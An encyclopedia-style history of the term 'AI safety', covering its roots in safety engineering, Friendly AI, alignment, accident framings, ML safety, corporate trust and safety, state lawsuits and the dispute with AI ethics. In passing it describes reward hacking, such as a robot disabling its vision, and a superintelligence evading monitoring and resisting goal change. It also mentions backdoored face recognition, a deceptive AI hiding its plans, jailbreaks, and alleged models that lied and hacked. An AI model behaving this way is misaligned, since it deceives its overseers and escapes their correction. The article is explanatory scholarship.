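# The term "AI safety": its origins, its competing meanings and how its use has changed

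## Before 2016: safety engineering, "Friendly AI" and the first uses of "AI safety"

"AI safety" refers to a research field, a set of company practices, an area of government policy and a political position. In its widest sense, it means work to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People who use the phrase disagree about which harms it covers, and part of that disagreement is older than the phrase. Engineers had a working definition of "safe" long before most of them applied it to AI, while the people who first organised around the fear that AI might wipe out humanity mostly used the word "friendly".

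A chatbot that encourages a user to harm himself is a very clear safety failure to a company team that protects users from abusive content. An engineer who certifies medical devices would probably agree. But someone who uses "AI safety" to mean preventing human extinction may find the conversation appalling and still say it belongs to a different field, or may care about it mainly as a small sign that the chatbot's makers could not get the behaviour they wanted.

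### What "safe" means to a safety engineer

Safety science is the discipline behind the certification of aircraft, cars and medical equipment. Its practitioners list the ways a system could cause harm, then measure risk by combining how likely each harm is with how severe it would be. A fault that kills someone once a century may therefore carry more risk than one that bruises someone once a year. They consider a system safe when the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which standards committees follow when they write safety requirements, restricts "harm" to injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. On that definition, the chatbot's encouragement of self-harm is a hazard because self-harm is injury, but a biased hiring decision is a hazard only if someone can show how it leads to one of the listed harms.

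Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the context. The same drug pump may be safe on a ward where a nurse checks it every hour and unsafe in a patient's bedroom. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, describes the usual way of handling this, which is to write a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one specific application in one specific operating environment. He thinks the car industry's own definition of safety, "absence of unreasonable risk", is too weak, since it amounts to a car that is not dangerous enough to recall. He compares this to food, where "non-toxic" falls well short of "edible". He also asks who deals with deliberate abuse of an autonomous system, or with the system leaving the environment it was designed for. Both questions are hard to answer for a general-purpose chatbot, because people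 use it for almost anything and a safety engineer can't judge a system until someone specifies its application.

In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli works from this tradition and asks what it means for the *use* of AI to be safe. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli start from the safety-science definition and argue that people discussing AI have since stretched the meaning of "safety".

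Some engineers applied these ideas to AI well before the current debates. In the early 1990s John Fox, who had worked on medical AI since the 1970s, set up a project called Rigorously Engineered Decisions to design software agents that people could trust with decisions in safety-critical settings. His book with Subrata Das, *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications*, came out in July 2000. In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, sent to an AI mailing list, Fox (2001) argued, as the book had, that safety was a critical research issue for the field. He worried that a system might contain programming errors or recommend bad practice, and that doctors who relied on it might lose their skills.

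Other engineers doubted that AI belonged in such settings at all. In 2000 Ken Firth, whose firm advised clients on safety-related systems, told a University of York mailing list that the stock answer to anyone who wanted machine intelligence in a safety-critical function was "you don't", and that customers were getting harder to refuse. The reluctance had a technical basis. According to *Safe AI* (2022), traditional safety engineering has dealt with deterministic, unchanging systems in well-defined surroundings. AI systems that learn do change, and they operate in largely unpredictable surroundings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, quoted an assessment that nobody can test every state of an unmanned vehicle, so "safe" comes to mean only "appears safe after this much testing". In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*,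 Dobbe (2022) still saw no consensus on how to diagnose the hazards of AI systems, and drew seven lessons for them from system safety, a field that has dealt with accidents in automated systems for decades.

### Existential risk and "Friendly AI"

The other line of thought starts from a prediction that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines. He called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, traces the fear that such machines would make people redundant to the same period.

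In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. By then Eliezer Yudkowsky was working on the AI version of the problem at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was founded in 2000 and became MIRI in 2013. He described the goal as "Friendly" AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features that a benevolent AI would need; Yudkowsky had circulated an earlier version for open commentary in the spring of 2001. Its abstract includes "safe" in a list of ways an AI might act: "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". The list contrasts "safe" with "uncaring", which a safety engineer would not do.

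The engineer's definition fits this problem badly because it needs a level of acceptable risk, which industries have tended to find by having accidents. In MIRI's interview *John Fox on AI safety* (2014), Fox noted that quite a few boilers exploded before high-pressure steam engines got their governors. Nobody could learn from an accident that caused human extinction. The Friendly AI writers also doubted that any outside restraint would hold a mind much cleverer than its keepers, so they focused on the machine's goals rather than on confinement, which could make a machine safe without making it friendly.

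An early critic of the programme, Hibbard (2003), objected in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that the institute had failed to see how much creating "safe AI" depended on politics. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's mission changed from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI.

### Yampolskiy's "AI safety engineering"

In 2011 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave a paper in Thessaloniki subtitled "Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach". Machine ethics was the project of building machines that make moral decisions. Its supporters had their own safety argument, which Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine* lays out. They argued that computers and robots must become moral reasoners to be safe, because designers cannot always predict what a complex system will do in new circumstances.

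In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, which appeared in print in 2013, Yampolskiy called both this and the proposal to give robots rights misguided. He wanted a new science of safety engineering for intelligent agents. He challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe even under recursive self-improvement, in which a system redesigns itself and the improved version does the same.

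*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, an expanded version by Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox for the journal *Topoi*, gives the reasoning in more detail. (Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, is not the John Fox of medical AI.) They argued that law and punishment may restrain a robot about as capable as a person, but a far more capable machine could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and would need nothing from people. Written rules would do no better, because no set of rules covers every situation and a cleverer agent will find the gaps. Passing a moral test would prove only that the machine can predict human answers. Intelligence does not bring kindness either. A very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and it would protect that goal from change, since it would be less likely to achieve the goal if it stopped wanting it. Such a system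 would take the matter and energy it needed, including what people need to live. Yampolskiy and Fox expected human extinction as a side effect, and thought that fears of machine *domination* projected a human motive onto machines.

That left the machine's goals, which had to cover the whole range of human values and survive thousands of generations of redesign. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check. Yampolskiy and Fox called this the grand challenge of AI safety engineering. They acknowledged obstacles including Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. An AI that has to prove the safety of a successor with the same rules of reasoning may run into that limit. They also conceded that nobody could yet prove formally that a system would preserve its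 goals.

This is a much stricter standard than the one used in safety engineering, from which the name was borrowed. Engineers use a safety case to argue that risk is acceptable, but Yampolskiy and Fox wanted mathematical proof for powerful machines. They accepted the engineers' standard only as a stopgap. Keeping an AI in sealed hardware and letting it answer only "safe questions" (those with fixed options, whose answers a person could verify without the AI's help) would not guarantee safety, they wrote, but would lower the risk while machines were still weaker than people.

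Yampolskiy and Fox held that research on mail sorting or spellchecking posed no existential risk and needed no restriction. They considered research towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human ability or better across the board, unethical unless safety was designed in advance, and thought review boards like those in medicine should be able to limit or ban it. They wanted designers to avoid the question of robot rights by building tools that feel no pain and want no freedom. Much of what was new in the paper was terminology. "Friendly AI" appears near the start in a list of variants of machine ethics, a literature that Yampolskiy and Fox thought had made no real progress. By the end, they use "Friendliness" as a technical term for what every powerful machine must have.

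### Did Yampolskiy coin "AI safety"?

He is often credited with coining the term. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025) credits him in its headline, and the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* says he "literally coined" it.

This is wrong as a claim about the two-word phrase. In the mailing-list argument over Friendly AI in May 2003, eight years before the Thessaloniki paper, Hibbard wrote that "the proper domain for ensuring AI safety is the AI's values", as opposed to its reflective thought processes. Schoon (2003) quoted the sentence in a reply on 14 May, and it appears again in Hibbard's answer two days later. Hibbard was also using the phrase in recognisably its later sense. He was discussing how to keep a very powerful AI from doing harm, and he located the problem in its values, as Yampolskiy and Fox later would.

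The research is older still. Yampolskiy himself cited work by Diana Gordon (later Gordon-Spears) from 1998 to 2004 as a beginning in the area. *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (Gordon, 1998) introduced the idea that some kinds of learning preserve guarantees about an agent's behaviour, and Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, published in 2000 from a US Navy laboratory, develops it. Her agents follow plans with a finite number of states. A program checks that no state an agent can reach breaks a rule such as "Never delete a user's file". When the agent learns, its plan changes and the guarantee may no longer hold. Gordon proved that certain changes, which she called "safe", can never break certain classes of rule. For other changes, she devised faster ways to recheck the plan.

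This is a small-scale version of Yampolskiy's challenge of keeping a guarantee while the system modifies itself. But Gordon's guarantees were constraints that a user had written down, and Yampolskiy and Fox thought constraints worthless against a superintelligence. Others were also working on the safety of learning systems. In 2002 AAAI, the main American AI association, held a symposium called *Safe Learning Agents*, whose listed papers range from adaptive cars to reinforcement learning control.

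None of these titles contains the exact words "AI safety", so they are evidence about the field more than about the phrase. Yampolskiy and Fox's wording is evidence about the phrase, because they introduce "AI Safety Engineering" as a new term, then in the next paragraph mention a common theme in "AI safety research" without explaining the expression, as if readers already knew it. The article *AI safety* on Kris Yotam's wiki, copied from Wikipedia, credits Yampolskiy only with the longer term, which seems right. It is unclear from the record who first wrote "AI safety". Hibbard's sentence is an early use, but there may well be earlier ones, since anyone could have combined two such common words.

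### Control, alignment and "robust and beneficial"

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument about extinction to a wide readership in 2014. He called the central difficulty the "control problem", meaning how a project that builds a superintelligence can ensure that the superintelligence does not harm the project's interests. A comment in the forum discussion *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* notes that this definition covers more than extinction, but that the context shows Bostrom was writing about extinction and not harms such as gender bias. The word "safely" was also coming into wider use. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky used it for AI that approaches human intelligence, but for AI beyond that level they wrote of ensuring that AIs use their intelligence "for good rather than ill".

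By 2014 MIRI was using "AI safety" freely and applying it to earlier work as well. In August it wrote about "AI safety engineering" for both narrow and general AI. In September its director, Luke Muehlhauser, opened the interview with John Fox by saying that Fox had spent many years studying "AI safety issues". Fox accepted the description, though he said it was not yet clear what "safe" meant in computational terms.

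Then the institute changed its vocabulary again. Drafts of its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. That month Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, published an essay that used the phrase "value alignment problem". According to one recollection from MIRI, Russell suggested the word before anyone used it in public. Asked years later, Russell said he had not coined the name. A paper called "User-Agent Value Alignment" was on the programme of the 2002 symposium, but few people cited it, and any influence on Russell is speculation. The origin of this label is therefore uncertain too, though MIRI clearly did much to spread it.

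AI alignment means getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what a person or institution wants. MIRI dropped "value" from the term because learning human values was only one part of the problem. Writers close to the institute later objected to "safety" as well, arguing that it suggests a separate job to be done after the machine is built, whereas nobody studies "bridge safety" separately from building bridges that stay up. Alignment and safety are different properties. A system that helps a poisoner is aligned with the poisoner but unsafe for everyone else, and a system that refuses every request may be safe but useless.

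In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the best-known public statement of the period, an open letter called "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". The title did not use the term "AI safety". The letter, which many leading AI researchers signed, called for research to ensure that AI systems do what people want them to do. The accompanying research document divided the technical work into verification (did we build the system right?), validity (did we build the right system?), security against manipulation, and control once a system is running. It also covered the economics of automation and the law of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million to distribute to researchers. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* described the technical research that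 a donor might fund as work on "robustness, predictability, and goal-alignment".

Researchers who thought talk of extinction was far-fetched could sign such a letter alongside those who mainly worried about it. The wording that allowed this was vague, since "beneficial" excludes almost nothing. "Robust" was closer to something a machine learning researcher could test, and in June 2016 a group of machine learning researchers proposed defining the field in terms of accidents.

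## 2016 to 2022: safety as accident prevention, and the narrower names that followed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined an accident as unintended harmful behaviour arising from the "poor design" of an AI system in real use. Its six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted problems that machine learning researchers could start experimenting on at once. They mentioned in a parenthesis that public discussions often used "AI safety" to mean reducing accident risk. The title and that parenthesis gave a loose phrase a definition that even people who doubted the danger of superintelligence could accept.

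### The five problems and the cleaning robot

Most of the paper is about systems that learn by pursuing an objective function, a formula that scores the system's performance. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

A designer may write down the wrong objective. If a cleaning robot's score depends only on speed, it may knock over a vase in its way, which is a negative side effect. It may also score well without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can disable its vision or cover the mess with something it can't see through.

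Scalable oversight is the problem that arises when the designer knows what she wants but it is impractical to check often whether the robot is doing it. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside stray phones. When unsure, it could ask the staff whether they have lost anything, but nobody will answer that question all day, so the robot has to behave well with very little feedback.

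The learning may also go wrong even when the objective is right. The robot has to experiment to find good ways of mopping, and safe exploration is the problem of keeping it from sticking a wet mop in an electrical socket while it does so. Distributional shift is a change between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it works. If the robot's owners move it from an office to a factory floor, habits that were harmless in the office could injure someone.

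The discussion of side effects shows what "concrete" meant. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking vases, but she can't list everything else it should leave alone, so she might penalise change in general. The simplest version measures the distance between the room's current state and its starting state, but a robot with that penalty would try to stop anyone from changing the room. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues had no solution, but a graduate student could test their ideas, which was not true of "friendliness".

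"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged the argument that a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal could be disastrous, and cited Bostrom's book for it. But it argued that people could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, and that raising them could lead to speculation that lacked precision. It said the five problems would probably become more important as systems grew more capable, and described the risk of larger accidents as "more difficult to gauge". Someone who worried about extinction and someone who worried about factory robots could work on side effects together without resolving their disagreement.

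Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but treated these as separate topics. Near the end they added transparency, meaning the study of what a complicated system is doing, and abuse, meaning the use of AI to attack people. A footnote separates abuse from security according to whether the attacker controls the system that does the harm. A criminal who trains a program to break into websites does control it, while one who fools a face recognition system is attacking someone else's legitimate system. The heading over this list is "Related Problems in Safety", which places privacy and fairness within safety even though the paper did not treat them as accidents.

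### Harm without a design error

The definition depends on what the designer intended. If someone builds a system to design poisons and it works as intended, any deaths it causes do not count as accidents.

Seven months before the paper appeared, Yampolskiy (2015) had criticized this emphasis in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*. He observed that most work in AI safety dealt with systems that are dangerous because of poor design, and argued that malevolent design was the most important problem. He sorted the ways an AI could become dangerous into eight categories, based on whether the danger arises before or after deployment and whether it comes from deliberate action, a mistake, the environment, or the system's changes to itself. The 2016 definition mostly covers the categories for mistakes.

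Yampolskiy's main argument was that a person who wants a harmful AI can also build in every other kind of flaw, so such an AI would be the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. He also thought sceptics would find deliberate dangers harder to dismiss. They could wave away accidental dangers as side effects that might never appear in a finished system, but they could hardly say that of a machine built to kill. The argument shows that the worst deliberate system is at least as bad as the worst accidental one. It does not show that malevolent design matters more overall, because Yampolskiy did not say how likely each is.

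Another difficulty is that whether behaviour is harmful, or a design poor, depends on who is judging. In one of his examples, the Islamic State correctly builds an AI to enforce its version of religious law. The AI would do what its designers intended, but people in the West might well call it malevolent.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested three of the taxonomy's five problems against real cases. For each problem, they found a deployment that fitted the description and asked what had gone wrong. The workshop paper seems to be several years older than its posting date, since its references stop in 2020.

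They used two fatal crashes as examples for safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida after failing to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. Press reports focused on these perception failures. Both cars also had a human driver who could take over but did not prevent the crash, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes in the United States, examined that human oversight too. Uber's managers could review their test drivers' behavior but rarely did, and this driver kept looking at a phone; the board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In the Tesla case it named the driver's overreliance on automation among the causes.

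Raji and Dobbe used the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, as their example of side effects. The contest exposed subscribers' private viewing records, and a class action followed. Netflix had risked its subscribers' privacy for a better product, and Raji and Dobbe concluded that the usual framing assumes a benevolent designer.

For scalable oversight, they chose the example of IBM Watson's cancer adviser, in which a Houston hospital invested $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journals. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

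Three hand-picked cases can't show how often accidents have such causes. The Watson case is a weak example of harm, since the programme closed before any doctor used the tool with a patient. The crashes are much stronger evidence because they were unintended and harmful, and anyone looking only for a faulty objective or a gap in the training data would have missed what the investigators considered the cause. Raji and Dobbe wanted a "socio-technical" framing that included managers, users and bystanders as well as the software.

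### The proposal to say "AI accidents"

In 2017 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, proposed that those worried about existential risk should often say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". The proposal took its definition of an accident from *Concrete Problems* and applied it to accidents of every size. Its examples ranged from a self-driving car crash to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligence that makes paperclips at humanity's expense. In between were software in the justice system that had inadvertently learned to be racist and a household robot that cooks the cat when told to cook something for dinner.

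This stretched the definition, because Amodei and colleagues had set fairness aside. But racism in sentencing software is an unintended harm caused by bad design, so it seems to fit the definition.

The contributor openly gave strategic reasons for the change, comparing it to the choice between "gun control" and "gun violence prevention". "AI risk" made newcomers think of science fiction, whereas "accident" made it immediately clear that nobody was predicting malice. Sceptics who cared about small accidents would disagree with people worried about AI only over the most severe ones. In a government department, an official might look foolish for raising extinction, but the new term would already cover it as the largest kind of accident, and someone would have to argue for excluding it.

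Some commenters liked this, including a public policy student who usually got funny looks when mentioning AI risk. Others thought it would backfire. One predicted dilution, because 90% of robotics could pass as accident prevention (robots are always crashing into things) and university departments would relabel their work to get the money, as chemists had done with "nanotechnology". The contributor replied that any spillover of funding would probably go to the less popular work on advanced AI, which is a reason for wanting both under one name. Another commenter foresaw a motte-and-bailey, in which people defend a modest claim when challenged ("we should prevent accidents") and return to a bold one afterwards (Bostrom's and MIRI's account of superintelligence).

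A commenter also objected to the word "accident" itself. An accident is a departure from how a system normally works, the commenter wrote, whereas the worry about advanced AI is that its normal working would be destructive, because nobody knows how to write a specification that is safe for a very capable system to follow to the letter. The contributor had pointed out earlier in the exchange that "poor design" covers more than bugs. That is true of the 2016 definition, but the proposal was about audiences, and the point does little to help an audience that hears "accident" and has never read the definition.

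### Was "AI safety" a euphemism?

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who later became a founding research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, believes that "AI safety" itself caught on for similar reasons. In his account, people worried about extinction adopted the phrase around 2015 to make their subject respectable by broadening it to include problems such as self-driving car crashes. He gives *Concrete Problems* as an example. He thinks the effort partly succeeded but had a downside. His fellow research director at the institute called himself an AI safety researcher, but not an *existential* safety researcher.

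This is one participant's reading, but at least one other person shares it. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, from a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast. Critch recalled that people who cared about extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. He was not sure this had been a mistake, because before 2018 it was hard to talk about negative outcomes at all. But he had repeatedly heard people say that self-driving car navigation was "not really AI safety", which makes no sense to anyone who does not know about the euphemism.

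Critch and Krueger have written together, so their accounts are hardly independent. MIRI was already using "AI safety" freely in 2014, so the 2015 date they give can only mark the term's wider adoption. Amodei and colleagues gave a different reason for avoiding extreme scenarios, which was to be more precise, and they openly discussed superintelligence and cited the main book on it. Some people probably did use "AI safety" as a euphemism, but others meant it literally.

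### "AI existential safety"

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, tried to remove the ambiguity with a new name. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They suggested this was partly because most relevant work also applies to smaller problems, which researchers find easier to explain. They limited their scope to human extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it is bad.

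They held that the AI of 2020 posed no existential risk, but that safety work on it might still help later. That work might also do harm, if a technique that worked on weak systems gave people false confidence and then failed on strong ones. Present-day ethics mattered for a similar reason. Unfair or unaccountable AI does not usually injure anyone directly, but a society that governs very powerful systems badly could be in danger from them.

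In November 2020, Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* turned this into a set of definitions. It used "AI safety" for getting AI systems, from those in cars to superintelligences, to avoid risks of any size. "AI existential safety" meant preventing AI from posing risks to humanity at least comparable to extinction in moral significance. This is broader than the definition in ARCHES but less concrete, because people can disagree about which other outcomes are as bad as extinction. "AI alignment" kept its usual narrow meaning of getting a system to do what someone wants.

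He expected that using "safety" to mean "existential safety" would stop working as more people took up safety research. He thought extinction deserved attention without being confused with car crashes, and that ordinary safety was worth keeping as a broad aim around which people could form alliances. He had a more substantive reason for separating alignment from existential safety. Alignment research usually considers one person and one system, but if everybody had an AI that faithfully served its owner, the combined effect could still be ruinous, much as drivers who each want to get to work together produce pollution that none of them wants. He said about half his motivation for writing was the concern that alignment alone would not be enough.

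Critch then scored ten research areas on how helpful further work in each would be to existential safety. He called the scores entirely subjective. They nearly reverse the priorities of the 2016 paper.

| Research area | Treatment by Amodei and colleagues | Score from Critch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness to changed conditions | One of the five problems | 1/10 |
| Minimising side effects | One of the five problems | 4/10 |
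| Fairness | Set aside | 6/10 |
| Interpretability | Set aside, as "transparency" | 8/10 |
| Accountability | On neither list | 8/10 |

Robustness scored low because companies need it before they can sell a product. Critch reasoned that they would fund it anyway, and that extra research would mostly bring the release date forward. Accountability scored high because research can help governments make demands of companies. A pharmaceutical company needs certification to develop a synthetic virus and has to submit to outside audits, while a technology company could develop a dangerous algorithm in private with almost no rules. Regulators rarely require what looks impossible, so researchers who show that a demand is feasible make it harder for companies to refuse.

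Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, disagreed about robustness. He argued that if companies weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, better research should make the systems they release more reliable, not just lead to earlier releases. Critch replied that reliability dominates the decision so strongly that he treats it as the only factor. His score of 1/10 for robustness therefore depends on a guess about how companies behave, and someone could accept all his definitions and still give it a 6.

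The high score for accountability also drew objections. Daniel Filan argued that real demands for accountability are often unjust or useless, for instance when established companies capture their regulator. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, noted that regulators in that industry already require a paper trail and audit it. He said regulators could immediately require the same of AI companies, without new research.

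The name caught on to some extent. The history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* has "AI Existential Safety" in its subtitle. Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition*, research on preventing car collisions, or on stopping racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending, qualifies only if it belongs to a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. The 2017 proposal had put almost exactly these cases at the bottom of its scale so that sceptics would feel included.

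### "ML safety"

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by contrast, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) named the field after machine learning (ML), the discipline whose researchers they hoped to recruit. They defined ML safety as ML research that makes the adoption of ML more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", where long-tail risks are rare but extreme events. Two of the paper's four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written *Concrete Problems*.

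They divided the field into four areas:

- Robustness means withstanding unusual events and attackers. A self-driving car should know what to make of a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down.
- Monitoring means noticing hazards, including malicious users and hidden functions. Somebody might have trained a face recognition lock to open for anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery.
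- Alignment means giving systems objectives that represent human values and hold up under pressure. One program in a boat-racing game got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.
- Systemic safety means reducing dangers in the surroundings, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by institutions. Nuclear weapons were a reliable technology during the Cold War, and misunderstandings still brought humanity close to disaster.

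This includes much of what the 2016 definition left out. Misuse and security are now part of safety, and fairness is one of the values that a system should learn. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also describes the scope as wider than that of Amodei and colleagues, who concentrated on robustness and alignment. Alignment, which was MIRI's name for the whole problem, is now one of four areas.

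Concern about extinction was part of the motive for the 2021 paper, but not part of the case it made to readers. In a 2022 post that he co-wrote, Hendrycks explained that the paper was for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed a long discussion of extinction. The post belongs to *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series proposing that safety research should follow the methods that already work in machine learning, alongside existing approaches. The post revisits many of the paper's research areas and relates them to extinction. For example, the paper's reason for making models honest was that human supervisors need accurate information, while the post's was that a deceptive AI could hide its plans until people could no longer stop it.

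Hendrycks had given his reasons in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter. He argued that agendas dealing only with artificial general intelligence would never attract enough researchers, and that the few people already worried about extinction could not make all the necessary small improvements themselves. He planned to win over the machine learning community with interesting problems and prestige rather than "alignment philosophy arguments".

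Critch wanted people to say "extinction" when they meant it, while Hendrycks wanted them to do useful work whether or not they had ever thought about extinction. Hendrycks's method has the drawback that Krueger described. A student who joins the field to work on stop signs may reasonably conclude that the field is about stop signs, and choose the next project accordingly. That matters a great deal if Critch's scores are roughly right, but much less if Christiano is right that reliable systems are valuable at every scale. Neither of the newer names replaced "AI safety", and Hendrycks himself returned to it for the title of a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*.

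## Company safety teams, AI ethics and the dispute over which harms count

While researchers argued over accidents and extinction, many people in technology companies already had "safety" in their job titles for a different kind of work. Trust and safety teams at social media companies write the rules about what users may post, remove posts that break them, and protect children and other vulnerable people from abuse. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, chatbot makers needed similar work for text that their own systems wrote. Because a chatbot's answer reaches the user at once, they couldn't rely on removing it after a complaint, as moderators can with a post. Developers therefore filter the model's inputs and outputs and train it to refuse some requests, and these refusals are probably the only part of AI safety that most users ever see.

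OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the company's August 2025 account of how it tested the model, covers both this kind of safety and the older kind. One set of tests checks whether the model produces disallowed content, such as hateful material, sexual content involving minors or instructions for self-harm. Another part applies the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development.

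The content tests measure how a model responds to forbidden requests, while the Preparedness tests mostly measure what it is able to do. A model could therefore refuse every hateful request and still count as dangerous because of its knowledge of biology. Tests of jailbreaks, or attempts to trick a model out of refusing, matter for both, since a trick that produces an insult may also produce a recipe for a toxin.

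Companies also moved staff across these boundaries. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that Google had moved 90% of the Responsible Innovation Team, an AI ethics group, into Trust and Safety.

### Safety as a promise to customers

State attorneys general in the United States have taken up the consumer sense of "safety", treating it as a claim that a company makes about its product. The Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI on 1 June. News From The States reported that the complaint opens with a screenshot of ChatGPT's parental control policy, including the words "Built with safety in mind".

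Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October under their consumer protection laws. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves, and that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests for safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states coordinated the suits, share counsel and used long identical passages. The suits are therefore better evidence of one legal strategy than of eight states independently reaching the same idea of safety.

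Most of this falls under trust and safety, but the same lawsuits also describe rogue models that hacked into other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. Idaho's complaint goes from "lost loved ones" to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" within one sentence. A researcher might assign these harms to different fields, but the states can combine them because both support the same accusation, that OpenAI called its product safe when it had reason to know otherwise.

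OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them, and that it was reviewing what it calls "misaligned models". Fortune noted that some of the allegations may be out of date because OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

Texas sued later in October. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety, seeks sweeping reforms and fines* (Smalley, 2026) lists the remedies the state wants, including barring minors from ChatGPT and having a court-appointed expert approve new models. Barring minors is ordinary child protection, but expert approval is closer to the outside audits that Critch wanted to help prevent extinction. California sued in November, again alleging both deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger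 the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

### The quarrel with AI ethics

AI ethics is work on the principles that AI should follow, and in practice it centres on fairness, accountability, transparency and present social harms. In a 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for guessing gender from photographs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. A safety researcher might first look for a badly specified objective, but AI ethics researchers tend to look at the institution that built or bought the system and the history behind its data. They also ask whose values an "aligned" system serves.

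Their main charge against the safety side is that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from harms that are already happening, often to people with little power. Gebru made a version of this charge in a *Wired* essay called "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) call the result critics fear "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative catastrophe.

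In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. Two years earlier Hendrycks had left extinction out of the case he made to academics. Now newspapers were reporting a warning about extinction from an organisation with "AI Safety" in its name, and the public association between safety and extinction was probably never stronger.

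Critics answered within months. In July the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, wrote in *Science* that making AI safe also means protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. In November Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) interprets this as the question "safety for whom?", which people worried about extinction rarely ask because extinction would affect everyone. Harris was using "existential" in a different sense from Bostrom's. She was arguing about who deserves attention, and her question doesn't imply that extinction is unlikely.

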